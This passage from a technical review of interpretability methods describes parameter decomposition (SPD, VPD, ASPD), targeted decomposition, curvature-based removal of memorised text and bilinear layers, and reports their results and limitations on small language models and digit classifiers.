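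**The remainder.** The subcomponents never sum to the original matrix exactly. VPD treats what is left over as an extra part:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

With this remainder included, the parts sum to the weights by definition. The remainder's importance is always zero, so it must be removable on every input, like any other unneeded part. It can have high rank and could hide a lot of computation, so the last loss term, $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$, penalises the mean square of its entries.

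VPD also predicts importance with a much more powerful method. SPD predicted each subcomponent's importance from its own input alone, which can't show whether a later layer will cancel its effect. VPD uses one transformer that reads the model's activations at every layer and token position, including later positions, and predicts all the importances together. Based on its listed dimensions, this predictor has around 540 million parameters, while the language model it was built for has 67 million. Its size makes the random and worst-case masks more important, because without them the predictor could do some of the model's work by choosing which parts to switch on.

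| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | as large as the model | rank-one piece of a matrix | rank-one piece of a matrix |
| How it picks the needed parts | gradients, then top $k$ | a small network per subcomponent | one large transformer |
| How it tests removal | removes all but $k$ | random masks | random and worst-case masks |
| How it keeps parts simple | penalty on singular values | rank-one pieces | rank-one pieces and a frequency penalty |

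### From subcomponents to whole mechanisms

A mechanism may have a rank higher than one and may run through several matrices, so a full decomposition has to group the subcomponents. SPD's authors did this by eye. Bushnaq and colleagues propose an automatic method, which again looks for the shortest description. If there are $k$ groups, and group $i$ contains $r_i$ subcomponents and is in use on $s_i$ tokens, the cost is

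$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big)$$

Each time a group is in use, the description must identify it, which takes $\log_2 k$ bits, and include its contents, which adds $\alpha$ per subcomponent to the description's length. If two groups are merged, they need only one label instead of two when both are in use. But when only one is in use, the description must now include the other's contents as well.

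The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and keeps merging pairs, usually choosing one of the few cheapest merges. It continues until only one group is left, and then goes back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the cost. For two subcomponents that are in use equally often, merging pays if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $q$ is the probability that one is in use when the other is. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 20$, $q$ has to be above about 75%.

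The method counts only subcomponents that are in use at the same token position, so it would miss many mechanisms in attention layers, where one part may act at an earlier token and another at a later one. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they seldom used the groups in their analysis because the individual subcomponents were already fairly interpretable.

Grouping subcomponents after training also makes the removal test stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents form a single mechanism, removing only one of them isn't a meaningful test, but when neither is needed, VPD still requires that removing only one preserve the output.

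### The nonlinearity in the middle

VPD decomposes an MLP layer's input matrix and output matrix separately. A subcomponent of the input matrix reads a direction in the residual stream and writes to a set of neurons. A subcomponent of the output matrix reads a set of neurons and writes to the residual stream. If the output subcomponent reads the direction $v'$, the number it computes is

$$v' \cdot \sigma\Big(\sum_c u_c\,(v_c \cdot x) + b_{\text{in}}\Big)$$

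The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on the sum over all the input subcomponents, so we can't divide the result into a fixed contribution from each one. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 1.5, giving an activation of 0.5. The second lowers the activation by 1.5 if the first is present and has no effect if it isn't.

Parameter decomposition keeps the model's real neurons, so it also keeps the complicated way they combine their inputs. It can identify which pieces of the two weight matrices an input needs, but that doesn't determine what function connects them. A transcoder avoids this difficulty because each of its features has its own nonlinearity and writes its own direction.

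Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another, are not enough on their own to calculate the model's output. In a preliminary look at their language model's neurons, the interactions between subcomponents seemed simpler than they could have been, though the team considers this far from definitive.

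### Decomposing gradients, or only part of a model

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of the weights themselves. For each input, they take the model's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference. They then calculate the gradient, with respect to all the weights, of the difference between the two outputs. This gradient shows which small changes to the weights would move the output towards the reference or away from it. The method learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space such that a few of them are enough to rebuild the gradient for any input:

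$$\nabla_W D \;\approx\; V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla_W D$$

$V^{\text{in}}$ measures how much of each direction the gradient contains, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest of these amounts, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns them back into a gradient.

In the pentagon model, the method found five directions that were almost exactly parallel to the five true ones. The error in rebuilding the gradients was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues link to interference between features that are active together. Moving the weights along one direction mainly affected inputs that contained the matching feature.

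These directions don't have to sum to the model's weights, and a direction and its opposite are equally good solutions. They describe which changes to the weights would matter on an input, rather than dividing up the existing weights. Gradients are also reliable only for small changes. In the pentagon model, moving far enough along a direction switched a feature off completely, but Chrisman and colleagues found this less straightforward in more complex networks. SPD and VPD avoid the problem by removing the parts during training.

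The main obstacle to using SPD or VPD on large models is computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce it by looking only for the components that process chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large subtask. They add one high-rank component that handles all other inputs, so the method doesn't have to break down the rest of the model.

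## What parameter decomposition has found in language models

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published the first full parameter decomposition of a language model. They used VPD, the version of the method that trains against worst-case masks, on a model they had trained on part of The Pile, a large public collection of text. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

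The decomposition leaves out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. That leaves 24 matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP in each layer. VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents in these matrices but used only 9,972, where a subcomponent counts as used if its average causal importance is above one in a million. On average, 205 subcomponents have an importance above zero at a token position, which is 2.1% of those in use, or about nine per matrix.

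| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Active per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The number of subcomponents differs a great deal between layers. Layer 1 has 386 in its attention matrices and only 462 in the two matrices of its MLP, which has 3,072 neurons.

### How much of the model the subcomponents capture

If the subcomponents are correct, the model should still predict text well using only the ones an input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss with several kinds of mask, always leaving out the remainder (the part of each matrix that the subcomponents don't account for).

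| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

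"Pretraining compute recovered" expresses a loss as the share of the original model's training compute needed to reach it. A value of 10% means that the original model reached the same loss a tenth of the way through training. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so even a small increase over the final loss greatly lowers the percentage.

The second row includes every subcomponent, so its 82% shows only that the remainder is small. The row for importance above 0 is a better test of the short description because it uses only about 205 subcomponents per position. At a loss of 2.94, the probability of the correct token is typically about a fifth lower than in the original model.

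Random masks give a lower loss than all-or-nothing masks because they leave the supposedly unneeded subcomponents partly in place. Together, those subcomponents must still do something useful. Training also used random masks but never all-or-nothing ones, which may explain some of the difference.

Few other studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one in which an SAE with 16 million features replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10%. Their own figures of 8% to 27% are for all layers at once, but the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison is only rough.

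### What the MLP subcomponents respond to

A subcomponent's causal importance estimates whether the model's output on a given input depends on it. Its activation, $\lVert u\rVert\,(v\cdot x)$, measures how strongly it responds to that input, even if later parts of the model cancel the effect. Bushnaq and colleagues use both measures to work out what a subcomponent does.

One subcomponent of the MLP input matrix in layer 2 is important mainly on verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it has an importance of 1 on "do" and on the first "like", with activations above 12. On the second "like", which isn't a verb, its importance is 0 and its activation is 2.9. Both values must therefore depend on the context as well as the token.

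In the output matrix of the same layer, six subcomponents respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They respond weakly or not at all to the same characters elsewhere.

Other subcomponents are harder to describe. One in layer 0's output matrix is important on female names and words about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps mostly scientific ones. The researchers had a language model label the subcomponents and found that several labels missed part of what a subcomponent did. In an automated test of coherence, subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

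Most subcomponents of the attention layers span several heads. One pair in layer 1, for example, directs attention to recent tokens across many heads.

### Closing a bracket

Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction by learning a new set of importances for this prompt alone. The importances had to preserve only the prediction after "v", under both random and worst-case masks. This left 158 subcomponents.

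They then built an attribution graph. To calculate each edge, they took the gradient of the later subcomponent's activation with respect to the earlier one's, blocking any route through other subcomponents, and multiplied it by the earlier subcomponent's activation and importance.

The two largest direct contributions to ">" come from MLP output matrices, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3. The researchers removed these two subcomponents from the original model:

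| Removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The layer 2 subcomponent | 0.243 |
| The layer 3 subcomponent | 0.158 |
| Both | 0.046 |

Much of the lost probability goes to other symbols, such as ")". The model still seems to predict a closing symbol, so these two subcomponents mainly determine which kind. The drop in probability is good evidence that both matter, because the test left the rest of the original model intact.

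How the information reaches them is less certain. The researchers also made a graph of only 14 subcomponents by dropping the random and worst-case masks from the search. In this graph, attention carries information about "<" to the position of "v", where it reaches the layer 2 MLP. That MLP's output subcomponent promotes ">" directly and activates two input subcomponents in layer 3, one of which responds to closing symbols in general. These feed the layer 3 output subcomponent, so the two MLP layers work partly in sequence.

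The 14 subcomponents can predict ">" on their own, but the prediction fails completely under worst-case masks. They are best seen as the main route through a larger circuit, most of which the researchers describe only briefly.

### Editing the model by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They picked one of the six emoticon subcomponents in layer 2 and changed the direction it writes. They couldn't make "o" follow every colon, because colons have many other uses.

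Let $\hat{u}_o$ be the direction, with length 1, that most directly raises the score of the token "o". The edit replaces the write direction $u$ with $-\alpha\hat{u}_o$ and leaves the read direction $v$ alone:

$$W' = W - \big(u + \alpha\,\hat{u}_o\big)\,v^{\top}$$

The minus sign is there because $v \cdot x$ is negative on emoticons for this subcomponent. For example, if $v \cdot x = -2$ and $\alpha = 3$, the edited subcomponent adds $6\hat{u}_o$ to the residual stream.

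For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix. A LoRA adapter is a low-rank matrix added to the original weights, commonly used to fine-tune a model. Each training example was the first character of an emoticon with the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded predicting "o" after that character and penalised changes to the predictions on the surrounding tokens.

The comparison measured how much each method changed other predictions for a given increase in the probability of "o". An adapter trained on 10 examples changed predictions around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but it changed predictions in the rest of the text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples changed both less than the manual edit did.

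So the manual edit outperformed only the adapter trained on very little data, and only on text away from emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues also call the example "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to them. But this was the first editing technique they tried, and they think a better choice of write direction would have fewer side effects. They think such edits could be useful where labelled examples are scarce or where people need to understand the edit.

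The test also somewhat favoured the manual edit, because it measured the probability of "o" only where the chosen subcomponent was active. It wouldn't count a failure on an emoticon that activated only the other five subcomponents. The adapters' training examples came from the same subcomponent, so the adapters also benefited from the decomposition.

### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

Other researchers have saved computation by looking only for the parts of a model that it uses on a few inputs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025) applies SPD, VPD's predecessor, to GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

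The researchers first tested their version on a two-layer, attention-only model. The model had to find an earlier copy of a special token and repeat whatever followed it. SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit, with one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth.

With only two sentences, a decomposition can write new computation into weights that neither sentence uses, such as a rule in the last layer that outputs "golf", and then mark everything else as unneeded. To prevent this, the researchers added losses that replace a random subset of the layers and keep the original weights in the others. These losses penalize shortcuts that work only if the other layers have changed too.

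The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing either athlete's directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport, with little effect on the sentence about the other athlete. After the edit for Woods, the model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the edit had not removed the link from sport to athlete.

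The parts still have to sum to the original weights, but two sentences barely constrain what each part should do on other text. If every chosen input points along $(1, 0)$, a subcomponent that reads $(1, 0)$ and one that reads $(1, 5)$ respond identically to these inputs. On $(0, 1)$, however, they give 0 and 5, respectively. If the true read direction is $(1, 0)$, removing the second subcomponent would disrupt the model's output on text unrelated to the chosen sentences.

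Vigouroux and Sharkey (July 2026) address this by also training on ordinary text. Their targeted version splits each matrix into a few rank-one subcomponents and a catch-all, which is the original matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents. On the chosen text, the worst-case search can remove any share of the catch-all, so the subcomponents must be able to produce the output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all is never removed. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of text but never to the catch-all, so mechanisms used only on ordinary text end up in the catch-all.

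After checking the method on toy models, they applied it to Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, using two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". They found 77 subcomponents. When they ran the method on each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 had a close match: 18 only in the numpy run, 19 only in the pandas run and 32 in both. This is roughly what we would expect if the method finds real mechanisms.

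The full VPD decomposition, however, uses 1,708 subcomponents on the same two prompts. The counts differ partly because two mechanisms in the same matrix can merge into one subcomponent if they are always active together on the chosen text. The choice of text therefore affects how finely the method divides the model.

**A model for CSS only.** Vigouroux and Sharkey next applied the method to all the code in The Pile written in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. It found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. When the model ran on these alone, its predictions for CSS had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original's. On every other language they tested, the divergence was 2 or more, and the model often kept predicting a single token, such as "the" for English.

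The model's knowledge of CSS couldn't be erased by removing all 1,638 subcomponents, because the model needs many of them for other text too. But some were specific to CSS. One in an MLP input matrix, for example, was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing individual CSS-specific subcomponents made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

In the largest model in the study, which has 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, the method found 248 subcomponents for the numpy and pandas prompts. Removing the ones specific to a prompt stopped the model from completing it, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When the researchers decomposed the model without using ordinary text, every subcomponent they removed had large side effects.

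They then swapped the write directions of two subcomponents, one specific to each prompt, after adjusting their strengths. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They tried only two pairs, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP output matrix, and both swaps worked. Predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

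The swap is stronger evidence than the removals, because training directly encourages parts that are safe to remove but doesn't encourage parts with interchangeable write directions. Still, these edits involve short memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect general knowledge to be harder to edit.

The method may also miss backup mechanisms. If two mechanisms can each produce the right answer, the penalty is lower when the decomposition keeps one and leaves the other in the catch-all. Someone trying to erase a fact would then remove only one copy. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for subcomponents that mattered when the circuit ran alone but hardly mattered in the full model. They found some in the CSS decomposition and none in the numpy and pandas one, although they could judge only a small fraction of the subcomponents with their test.

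### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, work with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), ties every rank-one component to a feature of the residual stream. An encoder $s$ reads the residual stream vector $r$, and component $c$ is switched on whenever feature $c$ is active:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \mathbf{1}[s_c(r) > 0]\; u_c\,(v_c \cdot x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert Wx - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lVert r - D(s(r))\rVert^2$$

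The first part of the loss requires the active components to reproduce the matrix's output, and the second requires the same features to rebuild the residual stream through a decoder $D$, as in an SAE. VPD, by contrast, learns mainly from the model's final predictions, and Cao and colleagues argue that this signal becomes less useful as models get deeper.

They compared the two methods on one matrix from each of three models. In the interpretability test, a language model was given four text examples that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.2. In the editing test, they trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and removed the components that most affected one of its features. The score is how well the change was confined to that feature, divided by the same measure when random components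 were removed.

| | GPT-2 small, MLP input matrix | Gemma 2 2B, MLP output matrix | Qwen-3 8B, attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out: ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Odd one out: VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing: ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing: VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components scored no better than chance on interpretability, and removing the ones that seemed relevant worked no better than removing random ones. Poor tuning may explain some of this, since Cao and colleagues chose their own loss weights for VPD. But they tried adjusting its sparsity and ignoring small importance values, and neither changed their conclusions. A transcoder-style decomposition of the same matrices did better than VPD on nearly every measure.

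Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components each. They used the result mainly to study a known attention circuit, but one example concerns the MLP in layer 7. A component of its input matrix is active around the names NBC, ABC and Fox. The output component most strongly connected to it is active across news-related text and writes to later features for news, papers and tabloids. Cao and colleagues score connections by how often two components are active together and how closely the first's write direction matches the second's read direction. In its general form, this score ignores the nonlinearity between the two matrices.

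ASPD works on larger models partly because it has fewer requirements. Its components don't have to sum to the matrix or be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding losses for both requirements and found mixed or negative effects. But without the first requirement, a component may not be part of the model's weights, so subtracting it from the matrix, as in the editing test, can subtract something the matrix didn't contain. In this respect ASPD is closer to a transcoder than to VPD, and Cao and colleagues treat transcoders as a special case of their framework.

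Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, decomposed one MLP matrix of a still larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. They approximate a matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. With $h$ for the vector that enters the matrix, written as a row:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

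Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ form one unit, which reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. Fitting these units took less than 1% of the data that transcoders or VPD needed for the same accuracy. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, counting three of the attention matrices in each layer as one. Errors built up across the replacements, so they had to fine-tune the nonzero entries afterwards.

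They also had trouble with VPD. In their single-matrix tests, the original version never became accurate enough to compare circuits fairly, so they used a modified one.

A sparse unit that reads only a few coordinates of the residual stream isn't necessarily simpler than one that reads many, because those coordinates aren't special directions.

The methods keep different parts of the four requirements:

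| Method | Parts sum to the weights | Few parts per input | Removable in any combination | Simple parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | yes, with a small remainder | yes | random and worst-case masks | rank one, frequency penalty |
| SPD on two sentences | yes | yes | random masks | rank one |
| Targeted decomposition | only with a large catch-all | yes, on the chosen text | random and worst-case masks, on the chosen text | rank one |
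| ASPD | no | yes | no | rank one |
| Sparse weight decomposition | approximately | no | no | rank one, few connections |

### Separating memorised text from general computation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split MLP weights without training any new parts. They sort directions in weight space by loss curvature, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction.

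Earlier work had linked memorised examples to high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues average curvature over many texts, and directions that store individual passages tend to have a low average. Suppose a direction that all texts use has a curvature of 1 on each of 100 texts, and another direction, which stores one memorised passage, has a curvature of 20 on that passage and 0 on the rest. The first direction's average is 1 and the second's is 0.2.

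To estimate the curvature for a matrix $W$, the researchers record its inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ at its output over about 20 million tokens. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average of $aa^{\top}$, and $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ those of the average of $gg^{\top}$. Then

$$W = \sum_{i,j}\,(u_i^{\top} W v_j)\; u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

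These rank-one pieces sum exactly to $W$, but there are as many of them as entries in the matrix, and the method uses the same pieces for every input. Merullo and colleagues keep the pieces with the highest curvature until those pieces account for 60% of the total, and permanently remove the others. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 on one side and 3 and 1 on the other, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first accounts for 60% of the total, so they remove the other three.

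They edited the two input matrices of the gated MLPs in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, and measured how often the model could still complete memorised passages word for word. They compared the edit with one based on singular value decomposition (SVD) and with BalancedSubnet, a method that is given examples of text to forget and learns which weights to remove. They used perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to measure the damage to ordinary predictions.

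| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit removed most memorised text, including quotations that BalancedSubnet had not been trained on and mostly left in place. It also raised the loss by about 0.18. The SVD edit did about as well, so these results don't show that curvature is the best way to sort the pieces. The evidence for curvature is stronger in the 1B model, which still reproduced 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. The researchers used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so the method depends partly on such examples.

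The edit affected some abilities much more than others. The edited model's accuracy was 95–106% of the original's on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions with the relevant text in the prompt, 74–86% on questions that relied on the model's own knowledge, and 66–74% on mathematics. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised such sums or calculates them with directions it uses for little else.

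Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

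## Architectures whose weights can be read directly

Transcoders and parameter decomposition both start from a trained model, and the nonlinearity in the MLP layer complicates both. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer with a different function. Parameter decomposition keeps the layer but provides no simple description of how its pieces combine inside the neurons. Some researchers instead change the architecture before training, so that there is less to explain afterwards. Pearce and colleagues remove the nonlinearity from the gate of a gated MLP layer, which leaves a function that linear algebra can decompose exactly. A group at OpenAI keeps the nonlinearity but forces nearly all of the model's weights to zero.

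### Bilinear layers

A SwiGLU layer passes one linear map of the input through SiLU and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by another linear map. A bilinear layer does the same without SiLU:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = P\,g(x)$$

The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling $x$ quadruples the output. But every output is now a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, and we can list the weights in a table.

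Suppose we want to know what makes the layer write in some direction $u$, such as the one that raises the score of a particular token. Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be row $a$ of $W$ and $V$, and $p_a$ column $a$ of $P$. Then

$$u \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_a (u \cdot p_a)(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^{\top} M x, \qquad M = \sum_a (u \cdot p_a)\, w_a v_a^{\top}$$

Because $x^{\top}Mx$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose, $x^{\top}M^{\top}x$. We can therefore replace $M$ with the symmetric matrix $Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^{\top})$ without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $e_i$ at right angles to one another. If we give the eigenvectors length 1,

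$$u \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = x^{\top} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each term depends on how far the input points along one direction, and the terms don't interact. The size of $\lambda_i$ ranks the directions by how strongly they can affect the output. All of this can be computed from the weights alone. An extra input coordinate that is always 1 accounts for any biases in the layer.

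Take a single neuron with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, which writes in the direction $u$ with strength 1. It computes the product $x_1x_2$, and

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$ along $(1, 1)$ and $-\tfrac12$ along $(1, -1)$. With the eigenvectors scaled to length 1, the decomposition is $x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$.

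| Input | Term for (1, 1) | Term for (1, −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the coordinates are never negative, the neuron works like an AND gate, because either coordinate alone activates both terms equally and the terms cancel. The last row shows that, because of the squaring, an eigenvector responds the same way to a pattern and to its exact opposite.

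We can also use $Q$ to measure how strongly a pair of input features affects the output along $u$. If an SAE on the layer's input has features with directions $f_b$ and $f_c$, this strength is $f_b^{\top}Qf_c$. It is the same for every input, like the dot product between two transcoder features, but it describes the model's own layer.

### Image classifiers

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) first tried the method on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each digit has an output direction that raises its score, and each output direction has its own matrix $Q$. The eigenvectors of $Q$ are input directions, which can be displayed as images. Some look like a whole digit and others like a single stroke. The network had 300 dimensions, but keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered its accuracy by less than 1%.

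In the longer study that followed, Pearce and colleagues examined the digit 5. Its two largest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part of the digit. The negative ones are less intuitive, but generally detect signs that the digit isn't a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. On one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 were about equally active. The network still classified it as a 5, because the negative eigenvectors lowered the scores of the other digits much more than the score for 5.

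The researchers also tested the method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. A network has to accept an image if it resembles one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They trained a bilinear network on this task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. People who solved the original challenge needed the training data and a hint, but they were working on a different, non-bilinear network. The task also suits the method unusually well, because a squared dot product treats a picture and its negative alike.

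Pearce and colleagues also used the weights alone to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. For an eigenvector of the digit 3, they calculated a mask that overlaps with that eigenvector but not with the other leading ones. They did this without training anything or running the network. Adding the mask to images lowered accuracy considerably more than adding the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and the network often classified the images as 3.

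Some eigenvectors revealed overfitting. In networks trained without added noise, they gave weight to pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost never lit. A mask restricted to edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of images also caused errors. Adding noise to the training images removed these patterns, so how readable the eigenvectors are depends on training as well as architecture.

Eigenvectors also have to be at right angles to each other, and features often aren't. Suppose the output is $(a \cdot x)^2 + (b \cdot x)^2$, with $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. The eigenvectors point along $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. They reproduce the output exactly, but neither points along $a$ or $b$. Eigendecomposition alone therefore can't separate features in superposition, and Pearce and colleagues suggest combining it with dictionary learning.

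### Language models and the need for output directions

In a one-layer language model, the tokens themselves supply output directions. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained such a model on simple children's stories and read combinations of tokens from its weights. For one attention head, they listed the 100 strongest combinations that predict a quotation mark. In 99 of them, a verb such as "say" or "shout" came before a comma or colon.

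They also decomposed the direction for "swim", after subtracting the average direction of some other verbs. One positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals, and a negative one to water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain and puddles. The largest positive eigenvector responded both to "love to", which can precede any verb, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit". The researchers had to look at text that activated these eigenvectors to label them.

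In deeper models, a middle layer mostly writes information for later layers to use, so token directions are a poor guide to what it does. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the MLP outputs and used the SAE features as output directions. The decomposition of the weights is still exact, but the output directions now depend on the data used to train the SAEs.

The main example is in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters. One output feature is active on words like "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Input features for negation interact strongly with features for negative sentiment, but hardly with themselves. This is nearly the product $x_1x_2$ again, and the two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their effects cancel. When a negation is also present, the eigenvector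 with the positive eigenvalue has the larger effect.

These two eigenvectors predicted the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature was active. The researchers picked this circuit by hand, but they also tested many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These averages cover only tokens where the feature was active, so they don't show whether the eigenvectors can predict when a feature is inactive.

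The result also depends heavily on the SAE. When Pearce and colleagues trained one 16 times as long, its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59. So a layer can look simple or complicated depending on the chosen directions, and an SAE's reconstruction error doesn't show whether its directions are good.

Decomposing several layers at once quickly becomes impractical. Each eigenvector of layer 2 can serve as an output direction for layer 1, and each of these directions has its own set of eigenvectors. With 300 dimensions, one output has $300^2 = 90{,}000$ eigenvectors in a two-layer network and $300^3 = 27$ million in a three-layer network.

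### What bilinear layers cost

Shazeer had already found in 2020 that bilinear layers did better than plain ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with small six-layer models. The table includes ReGLU, a gated layer with ReLU in the gate.

| Loss after | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
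| The same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data, but it took longer per step, so the advantage almost vanished when training time was equal.

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained larger models, with about 500 million parameters, and found essentially no difference between bilinear and SwiGLU layers. Riggs also replaced the softmax in attention with a product of two attention patterns, which makes attention polynomial too, except for a normalisation step that Riggs kept. The resulting model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss.

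The 4% figure is rough because the new attention layers had extra parameters and Riggs counted every training step as equally fast, though optimised code made standard attention much faster. The modified models did much worse at a smaller size, perhaps because Riggs started from settings tuned for standard attention at that size. Allowing for all this, Riggs estimates that the true difference lies between 15% worse and 10% better.

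It may also be possible to convert existing models. SiLU belongs to a family of functions,

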